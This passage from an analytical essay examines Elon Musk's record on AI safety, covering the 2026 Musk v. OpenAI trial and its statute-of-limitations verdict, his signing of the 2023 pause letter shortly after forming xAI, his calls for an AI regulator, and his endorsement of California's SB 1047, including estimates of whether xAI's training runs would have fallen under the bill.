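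Musk had asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to himself. xAI would still have gained, because an order to unwind its largest rival just before a stock-market listing would have badly harmed that rival. OpenAI argued that this was the purpose of the suit. It also brought counterclaims over Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI in February 2025, which it called a "sham bid", and a judge refused to dismiss them that August, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

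The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and Musk was the first witness. According to Axios, he testified that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should control it, because this was the only way to stop it from "killing us all". He said the builders of artificial general intelligence should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", almost word for word the text he had sent Altman in December 2015.

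William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked Musk whether operating an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk". "So xAI suffers from that safety risk?" Savitt asked, and Musk answered, "Yes." Musk then narrowed his objection, saying he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, only against turning a non-profit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too".

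The narrower position is consistent with owning xAI, but it is a complaint about broken promises to a donor and has little to do with the danger of AI. If the profit motive makes a laboratory unsafe, it does so whether or not the laboratory started as a charity. Savitt also asked why Musk had not founded another non-profit in the eight years since he left. Musk replied, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). That answer explains his anger at OpenAI better than it explains the structure he chose for xAI in 2023.

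Altman gave his version two weeks later, saying that Musk had wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's claim that Musk wanted his own children to inherit that control. Altman said the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Sutskever and Brockman made the same objection in their 2017 letter, so Altman did not invent it for the trial. The story about the children is Altman's own recollection. Musk's lawyers used testimony from former colleagues to attack Altman's honesty, and pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake. Brockman disclosed that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

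Musk said that AI safety was behind the dispute, but the jury never weighed it. On the morning of 30 April the lawyers argued over how much witnesses could say about the subject, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss the danger of AI to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. She reminded Musk's lawyers that their client, "despite these risks", was building a company in exactly the same field, and remarked that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". Her ruling was sensible in a case about a charity's money, though it also spared Musk longer questioning about how xAI handles the risks he had described.

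### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted it and dismissed both claims as untimely, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed because it depended on the breach claim, as Local News Matters explains.

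The law gives a plaintiff a fixed number of years to sue, starting roughly when he knew or should have known of the wrong. According to devtake, the cut-off dates for the claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. Musk had testified that his trust in Altman faded in stages, and that he did not think "these guys are betraying their promise" until late 2022. The jury's answer means that he knew, or should have known, enough to sue before then. That conclusion is easy to understand given what Altman and Zilis had sent him in 2018 and 2019.

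The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had promised to keep it a non-profit, whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether anyone had breached that trust. The deadline question came first on the verdict form, and The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury never reached the allegations themselves. Musk was therefore right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but his phrase for the finding, "calendar technicality", understates the importance of a rule meant to stop people from waiting to see whether a venture succeeds before they object to it. The verdict did not clear Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity, but Musk was wrong to say in the same post that there was "no question" they had done so.

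Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). No ruling had been reported by early December. His chances look poor, because he would have to overturn a finding of fact that the judge said had "a substantial amount of evidence" behind it. Even a win would probably lead to another trial rather than a judgment against OpenAI.

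Musk also has antitrust claims before the same court over the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers put them on hold in 2025, but in July 2026 Musk won an order that could bring them up for consideration, as Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. They noted that the judge was sceptical. xAI also filed an appeal that month, in a separate suit that accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

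### Racing, profit or control

Musk did not object to racing. In the published emails he complains repeatedly that OpenAI is too slow, too poor or too far behind Google, and never that it is moving too fast. He proposed the merger with Tesla because he thought OpenAI was losing. He did approve of the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project, but by then he had left the board and thought OpenAI had almost no chance of catching up with the leaders.

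Musk seems to have objected to other people profiting from what he had donated, which is understandable but different from believing that profit makes AI dangerous. He was willing to give away tens of millions of dollars and turned down shares that would now be worth a fortune, which suggests money was not all he wanted. But he suggested a for-profit company before OpenAI existed, agreed to one in 2017, and then proposed putting the laboratory inside Tesla, whose directors owe a duty to its shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had warned him about that duty when he wanted to buy a chip company through Tesla.

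A desire for control fits Musk's record best. He accepted a shared board in 2015, when the laboratory was only an idea and there was nothing yet to control. Once it looked as if it might succeed, every plan he backed put him or his company in charge, and he stopped funding it when his co-founders objected. According to Axios, Savitt's questions implied that Musk's safety concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel". The timing of his complaints is consistent with that, but also with his having simply learned more about the people in charge.

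A defender can argue that Musk wanted control for unselfish reasons. If he sincerely believed that Page was indifferent to humanity's survival and that most other people were naive about the danger, then handing a powerful AI to a committee he did not trust would have looked reckless to him. He did write that he expected to end up with a quarter of the votes. I find this account of his thinking plausible. But Sutskever and Brockman had the same worry about giving control to him, and his best answer was to ask them to trust him. In a 2015 email, Altman had written that someone other than Google should build AI first, without saying who. In 2017 Musk proposed himself, and his co-founders decided that putting him in control would create the problem they had set out to solve.

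## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Within about three weeks in March 2023, he registered a company to build AI and signed an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models. OpenAI accuses him of bad faith, and the charge depends partly on which he did first.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should cover all the main developers, and outsiders should be able to verify it. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly.

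Other AI research could continue. During the six months, the laboratories would work with outside experts on shared safety rules, which would be independently audited. The rules had to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

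Musk had never signed anything as demanding as the pause letter. It called for a temporary ban, which governments would enforce if necessary, while the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles had not called for any halt.

Some of the letter's wording sat oddly with Musk's own position. The letter said that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and few tech leaders were more prominent than Musk. It also said that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, and could do the same with AI. Musk said three months later that he had never expected society to do so.

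The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained about this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly addressed the problem by describing training computation as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The institute did not suggest a figure, but any sensible threshold would have been far above what a newly registered company could reach.

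### The organiser and Musk's money

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The staff say the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it, and called it "quite hilarious" when people accused Musk of trying to slow down the competition.

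Reuters published Tegmark's remarks on 31 March, two weeks before the press found out about xAI. Tegmark may not have known that Musk already had a company that stood to gain if OpenAI slowed down.

Musk's money had helped start the Future of Life Institute, but by 2023 the institute did not depend on him. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. That is more than sixty times what Musk pledged in 2015. The institute took in about $625,000 in 2023, and Buterin's gift covered most of the shortfall. The institute says that Buterin has no part in its decisions, and that Jaan Tallinn, a board member, is the only donor who does. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation, Musk's charity, the institute's "primary" donor, then corrected the word to "major".

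Musk's donations are poor evidence that he was behind the letter, though they make it unsurprising that the institute asked him to sign. His fame helped spread the letter, and Reuters called the campaign "Musk-backed" in its headline.

### How people received it

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May. Some signatories besides Musk also had AI companies. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy ran the laboratory Conjecture.

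Several researchers whose work the letter cited objected to it. Mitchell thought it served the priorities of the institute's supporters and ignored harm that AI was already doing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, found it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about AI-generated propaganda, given a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter since he bought it. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cited, defended it and became an adviser to xAI in July.

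Others objected that a pause could not work, and Mollman (2023) collected some of their views in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year to warn about AI, said that if the research did not happen in the United States, it would happen in China. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI start-up Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable".

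No pause followed, but Tegmark still counted the letter a success because the Senate began holding hearings and politicians became comfortable asking about the subject.

### The order of events

The records give this sequence for 2023:

- 9 March: Musk forms X.AI Corp. in Nevada. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business register, gives this as the formation date and lists for-profit articles of incorporation with the same date. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* adds that Musk was the sole director and that the company could sell 100 million shares. Its secretary was Jared Birchall, the wealth manager who had registered the company that Musk wanted for OpenAI in 2017.
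- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute gives its letter this date.
- 29 March: The press reports on the letter, with Musk's name on it. Someone had shared the text on social media before the institute was ready to publish.
- First half of April: Business Insider reports that Musk has bought thousands of graphics processors for generative AI, as The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) recounts.
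- 14 April: The Nevada filing comes to light. AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) notes that Musk founded the company despite his recent call for a pause.
- 17 April: ETCentric's *Elon Musk Announces New Artificial Intelligence Venture X.AI* (2023) reports that the company has 10,000 Nvidia processors and a handful of staff, and that Musk is looking for investors and researchers.
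- 12 July: Musk presents xAI to the public.

Musk incorporated xAI before he signed the letter. The public documents do not give the day he signed, but the published letter refers throughout to GPT-4 and cites both the model's technical report and a news interview from 16 March. The text was therefore finished at least a week after the incorporation date in the Nevada record. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), in *Law*, a running report from the OpenAI trial, reversed the order and wrote that Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI.

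Musk registered the company before he asked for a pause, so he cannot say that he started it only after seeing that nobody would agree to one. He also registered it five days before GPT-4 came out, so its release cannot have prompted him, although he may have known roughly what was coming.

Musk's chip purchases and recruiting are better evidence of his intentions than the company's registration, since registering a company is cheap and does not commit anyone to training a model. Buyers usually have to arrange orders for thousands of processors well in advance, so he was probably making these preparations while the institute was collecting signatures.

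### What Musk left out

Musk did not mention his new company when he signed. As of 5 May, the institute's list of prominent signatories gave his position as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Mostaque and Leahy were listed as the heads of their AI companies, so readers could take their commercial interests into account. In March, readers could not do this for Musk unless they looked him up in the Nevada register. The institute may simply not have updated his entry after the news broke in April, but Musk knew about xAI from the start and could have told it.

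OpenAI based its charge of bad faith on this silence. In its 2025 counterclaims, it alleged that Musk quietly created a competitor and then, within days, "noisily supported" a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while others caught up. It also alleged that a few weeks later his personal lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents. The lawyer presented Musk as a worried former donor who wanted to make sure Microsoft was not taking advantage of OpenAI, and did not say Musk was building a rival.

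The dates support the first allegation better than the second. OpenAI says that Musk criticised it on national television two weeks after he got the documents, citing a CNBC interview from mid-May. He would therefore have received them around the start of May, when the press had been writing about X.AI Corp. for a fortnight. Even if the lawyer said nothing about the company, OpenAI could have read about it by then. In late March, however, Musk's interest was hidden from the people who read his name on the letter.

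### Musk's explanations

On 16 June 2023, at the VivaTech conference in France, Musk first explained why he had signed the pause letter. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, but he had wanted to state for the record that there should be one.

Tegmark had not expected an immediate pause either. In an interview six months after the letter came out, he said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Musk's explanation is therefore reasonable enough, since people do sign petitions they expect to fail, and a failed petition can still change what politicians are willing to discuss.

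Tegmark and Musk drew different conclusions. Tegmark complained to Albergotti about a "disturbing defeatism" among people who said superintelligence was bound to come. "It's not inevitable," he said. By July, Musk's stated reason for building xAI was much the same belief that Tegmark had criticized.

At VivaTech Musk also repeated his call for strong regulation, and said that AI would most likely turn out well but might end in catastrophe. He said that if there were an AI apocalypse, he would still want to be alive to see it. He made a similar remark at the launch of Grok 4 in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that he had lost hope than it first appears, because he was already talking this way when he was asking for regulation.

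Musk gave his other explanation in court on 30 April 2026, when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. According to Lopatto and Robertson, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it.

This is true but doesn't answer Savitt's question. A non-binding letter can work only through its signatories' reputations, which is a reason for them to be open about their interests. Musk could have given a better answer by saying that xAI barely existed in March 2023, or that he would have held it to the same pause as everyone else. The judge had barred discussion of extinction that morning, which may have made it harder for Musk to explain why he wanted a pause, but he could still have given either of those answers.

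### Did he want time to catch up?

A six-month pause would not have held xAI back. The company had no model, and the proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI could have spent the whole period hiring, buying chips and training its first models. It released its first product in November 2023, more than a month after a six-month pause starting in late March would have ended.

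A pause at OpenAI would have helped xAI catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI needed a year to produce its next model and xAI needed a year to match GPT-4. Without a pause, xAI would match GPT-4 just as OpenAI finished its next model. If OpenAI had to stop for six months, xAI would be level with the leader for half a year. The real gain would have been smaller, because OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, hiring researchers and planning its next model during the pause.

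Answering a question about foreign countries, the institute argued that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". This applies to xAI too, which could hardly have gone from nothing to the frontier in that time, though a company that is far behind benefits from any narrowing of the gap.

OpenAI's claim that Musk would gain most from the pause was less convincing. Google could also have used the time to reach GPT-4's level, and it had far more researchers and computing power than xAI, which had only a handful of staff. The pause would have helped Google, the rival Musk had long feared, more than xAI, so it would have been an odd plan if he had sought only his own advantage.

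Musk's explanation from June also weakens his critics' case. If he expected nobody to pause, he could not have been counting on a pause to gain time. His critics can answer that he said this only after the letter had failed, or that the letter could hurt OpenAI even if nobody paused. The second answer has some merit. Within days, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and the Future of Life Institute noted the request with approval. A rival of OpenAI would have welcomed such pressure, though there is no sign that Musk was involved.

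### Would he have accepted a pause?

Musk's defenders can point out that wanting everyone to stop is compatible with refusing to stop alone. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described the situation as "sort of a collective action problem". Each developer might prefer that all of them pause, but any one that paused by itself would fall behind and leave the danger much as it was. The institute believed that the leading laboratories would like a pause but kept going because of competition. Someone in that position can sincerely ask for a general pause while preparing for the likelier case that there won't be one.

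Only a weaker version of this defence holds. Musk formed xAI before he called for a pause, and he had chips and staff less than three weeks after the letter became public, so he did not build the company only because no pause came. He could still have been willing to stop if everyone else did. Most likely, he meant to build a competitor to OpenAI in any case, sincerely thought a pause would be good, and had no reason to worry about what it would do to his own company. If so, his signature was an honest statement of opinion, though he should have disclosed xAI.

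Private records from early 2023 could show whether this is too kind to Musk. The charge of bad faith would be much stronger if xAI's pitches to investors or recruits relied on OpenAI pausing. It would be weaker if Musk had told Tegmark about the company before signing the letter, or had told his first employees that xAI would stop at GPT-4's level as long as its rivals did. Neither of his public explanations includes a promise to stop there.

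Musk's signature cannot show whether he would accept a pause on his own company's work, because he was asking others to stop doing something xAI could not yet do. His willingness could be tested only once xAI had a frontier model and a limit would delay its next one. He was in that position by September 2026, when he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing.

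## Calls for a regulator and the endorsement of SB 1047

The pause letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop on their own. Musk had been calling for government oversight of AI since 2014, usually without saying what powers the overseer should have. In August 2024 he backed a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI.

### The 2017 speech to the governors

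In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, that governments usually set up a regulator only many years after people have been hurt and the public has protested, and over the industry's objections. He thought society could tolerate that delay with cars, aircraft and drugs, whose harm was limited, but not with AI, which he called "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He argued that governments therefore had to regulate AI before it did harm.

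He also argued that companies would not slow down voluntarily. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript of his remarks on AI, he said that companies "have to be racing" because a competitor with AI would crush one without it, and that shareholders would punish any firm that held back alone. He wanted regulators to tell every developer at once to "pause and make sure this is safe", and to let them continue once convinced that it was.

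Sundar Pichai described the same collective action problem in 2023. Musk had experienced the pressure himself at OpenAI, which needed far more money in 2017 to keep up with Google.

Musk proposed an agency that could halt a whole industry, but he left out most of the details, including what would trigger a pause and how regulators would recognise a safe system. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety. Rindels reports in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* that he expected some AI companies to "squawk" and threaten to move abroad. He doubted that they would go, and pointed out that Boeing had stayed in the United States.

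Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. He told Musk he was surprised by the idea of regulating "before we know exactly what we're dealing with" (Spokane Public Radio, 2017). Musk replied that the government should first learn what was happening in the field. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* describes Musk's plan as an agency that would gain insight before writing rules.

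That was a reasonable answer to Ducey, but it postponed the most important part of the speech, because an agency that is still learning can't make anyone pause. Musk retreated a little further on 2 August, when he told Tesla investors that insight "is different from oversight" and that the government needed insight before it could decide on rules. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and he complained of "straw man" accounts of his position. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, read these remarks as an attempt to "dial things back". The two statements don't contradict each other, since a temporary pause is different from an end to development, but a governor who had heard both would not have known whether Musk wanted an agency that could halt a project or one that only wrote reports.

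The warning had no obvious benefit for Musk's own companies, but CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that direct sales of cars by manufacturers, which Tesla depends on, came up in his private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut. He did not raise the subject on stage.

### The Senate forum and the talk with Rishi Sunak

In March 2023, the month he formed his own AI company, Musk told Tesla investors that there should be "some kind of, like, regulatory authority or something" to make sure AI served the public (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*).

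On 13 September 2023, Musk attended a closed meeting on AI to which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had invited more than 20 executives and advocates. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each participant got three minutes to speak. In the group discussion that followed, Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, raised existential risk. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI.

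Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed a new federal body to audit and license high-risk AI systems. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed licences. In his reported remarks to journalists, Musk neither backed the plan nor rejected it. He said that AI needed "a referee", that an independent agency like the FAA was "likely at some point", and that Congress was "not yet" ready, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*. The agency he described would again start by gathering insight, then propose rules, hear objections from the industry and look for a consensus.

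Taken literally, Musk's comparison with the FAA implies licensing, because the FAA certifies an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. His timetable implies a much slower process, with the industry objecting while the rules take shape. He seemed aware of this problem. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) quotes him saying that carmakers opposed seatbelts "for a very long time" even though the data showed that the belts saved lives.

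Hawley, who refused to attend, told reporters that executives liked the idea of regulation but balked at particular proposals, according to Communications Daily (2023). Musk had neither opposed nor endorsed a particular proposal. A person in the room told Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, that Musk advised the senators to worry about "deeper AI" rather than self-driving cars. He was especially concerned about data centres big enough to see from space. The advice suited Tesla, which was trying to build self-driving cars, but it also follows from his view of existential risk, since a faulty self-driving car endangers only the people near it.

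On 2 November he made the case again in London, at the end of the British government's summit on AI safety. He told Sunak that he dealt with regulators all over the world through his car, rocket and satellite businesses and disagreed with less than one per cent of their rules. He said that Silicon Valley developers who had never had a regulator were right to fear that one would be annoying, but that no one would want to watch a sport without a referee.

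A referee enforces rules that somebody else has written, so Musk's comparison leaves out the hardest part of regulating AI, which is deciding what the rules should be. When Sunak then asked whether governments could build expertise fast enough, Musk replied that insight and the ability to alert the public would be "very powerful" even without firm rules or any means of enforcing them. Sunak answered that "hopefully we can do better than that", according to the transcript in the magazine Skeptic. He had just described an agreement that governments should ideally test models before release, which was more concrete than anything Musk suggested that evening.

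Critics had attacked Sunak for inviting China to the summit, but Musk called the invitation "essential". He said the most common objection he heard to safety rules was that China would ignore them and take the lead. He thought the rules would be "somewhat of a moot situation" without China, but he believed China was willing to take part. He had discussed AI safety with its leaders earlier that year and found that they took it seriously. China had also joined 27 other countries in signing the summit's declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm but did not bind its signatories to prevent it.

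He had been more suspicious of China in July 2017, when he wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain their work. Tesla's large factory in Shanghai gave him a commercial reason to be polite in 2023. Still, anyone who believed that limits work only when they bind every serious developer would want China invited, though no American state could bind all those developers.

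### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The details below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed at the end of August.

The bill applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer) at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that trained a covered model further also became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation. University groups and most start-ups would have been far below these thresholds.

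Wiener's bill was about "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harm of comparable gravity.

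Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely, including every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety plan describing its tests for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and sensitive details removed, and give the state attorney general access to the full text. Before release, it had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

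Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would check each developer every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of important controls. They could not punish or silence employees who warned the attorney general about a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. It could also award damages and order the developer to change what it was doing. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider how the developer's safety plan compared with those of others with similar models.

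Lobbying had already weakened the bill. Among the main changes listed in Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), Wiener removed the criminal penalties and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and he lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". A nine-member board remained, but its main job was to approve the state's regulations and guidance, and it did not license models.

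SB 1047 would have given the state much less power than the regulator Musk described in 2017, which would hold all developers back until it was convinced they could safely continue. Under the bill, each developer would have decided for itself whether its model was safe enough, and would have answered to a court if it had been careless. But the bill would also have given the state powers to punish developers, which Musk had told Sunak the state could do without.

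### Supporters, opponents and Musk's post

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote on X, but he thought California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". The Hill's *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation* also quotes his claim to have advocated AI regulation "for over 20 years", though his documented public calls for it went back about ten.

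OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported it after Wiener accepted several of its proposed changes. OpenAI thought AI was a matter for the federal government, and it told Wiener in a letter that the bill threatened California's position as a world leader in technology, according to ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024). Wiener agreed that federal rules would be better but did not expect Congress to pass any. He said he would support a strong federal law that replaced his own.

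Researchers were divided too: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, while Yann LeCun of Meta warned that it would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, the US Chamber of Commerce and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposed the bill, while Hollywood's actors' union supported it.

Some opponents suspected regulatory capture. Fortune (2024) described a worry that AI rules would favour a few large developers, naming OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, but three of those five fought the bill. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side, their opposition proved the suspicion wrong.

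The blogger was especially pleased to have Musk's support. Opponents in Silicon Valley had presented the bill as the work of Democrats who disliked progress, a description that was hard to apply to Musk. The blogger guessed that Dan Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's support. Hendrycks was advising xAI, and his Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's three sponsors. This is some evidence that his appointment in 2023 was more than symbolic, though the blogger did not say what Hendrycks and Musk had discussed.

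### The veto

The bill passed both houses by large majorities, but Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large system even when the system did something simple, and it made no distinction for systems that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

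Newsom had a point about thresholds, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The $100 million floor would have exempted cheaper models however dangerous they became. But that is an argument for adding to the bill, and the veto left large models without binding rules as well. Astral Codex Ten noted that hardly anyone had opposed SB 1047 for being too lenient on small developers. It suspected that Newsom was obliging wealthy allies, in particular the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall attempt in 2021. Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, but the idea that he changed Newsom's mind is a guess.

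Newsom's other complaint, about how people use a model, applies better to ordinary products than to the disasters Wiener had in mind. A state can regulate a law firm that uses AI to draft contracts, but regulating a terrorist who uses it to design a virus would do little, so the only practical way to address that danger is to regulate the developer.

### What the endorsement could have cost xAI

The pause letter required nothing of xAI, which had no model to pause when Musk signed it. By the time he endorsed SB 1047, xAI was about to come within the bill's scope. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the company had just opened a new computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had designed it around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

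An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that xAI got 40% of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A single month of training would therefore have passed the computing threshold. Even at 20% use it would have taken two months, and developers often train their largest models for longer. The run would probably have passed the cost threshold too. Twenty-nine days on 100,000 chips is about 70 million chip-hours, or $139 million at an assumed cloud price of $2 an hour. The bill used market prices, so owning the chips would not have lowered xAI's cost under the bill.

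xAI could not easily have avoided SB 1047 by training its models in Tennessee. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention where the company or its computers were, and DT Next reported that xAI would be subject to the bill despite Musk's pledge to leave California.

The penalties were small for a company raising billions. On a $139 million training run, the maximum would have been about $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. Damages after a disaster could have been far larger. For a careful company, the main burdens would have been staff time, yearly audits and the risk that a court might find its precautions unreasonable. That risk was probably higher for xAI than for its rivals, because the court would have compared its safety plan with theirs, and Axios observed that Musk's AI efforts had often gone ahead "with fewer safeguards than rivals".

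Critics can answer that the bill would have hurt OpenAI more. OpenAI had far more users, so its models had more opportunities to cause harm. It was also losing safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Hetzner that nearly half of the company's AI governance staff had left, and he had given up his own shares rather than sign a strict non-disclosure agreement. The bill's whistleblower protections would have made it easier for people like him to take their concerns to the state. Musk was suing OpenAI for the second time that summer, so he presumably did not mind that the bill would hurt it.

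xAI's position behind OpenAI probably made it easier for Musk to endorse SB 1047, but it does not explain the endorsement very well. The bill would not have stopped OpenAI from training anything, so xAI would have gained little time to catch up. Audits and safety plans cost a young company about as much as an established one, and the young company has less revenue to pay for them. Google and Meta were also behind OpenAI in 2024 and both opposed the bill, so being behind was not enough to make a company support it.

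The day after Musk's post, the cryptocurrency investor Ari Paul accused him of wanting "a regulatory moat" to keep competitors out now that he had finished his data centre, in a remark that Binance reproduced. But SB 1047 would have done little to keep competitors out, since it exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model, and a newcomer who could spend more could also afford an auditor.

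Musk also risked annoying people whose goodwill he valued, as he acknowledged in the post. Andreessen, for example, had come out for Donald Trump that summer, as Musk had. On the other hand, Musk only wrote a post. He could not have known whether it would change any votes, and because his support probably wouldn't decide the bill's fate, endorsing it risked little for xAI in practice. But he did endorse a specific bill that would have bound his own company within months, while his largest competitors were fighting it. That makes the endorsement better evidence of his sincerity about regulation than the pause letter or any of his remarks about referees.

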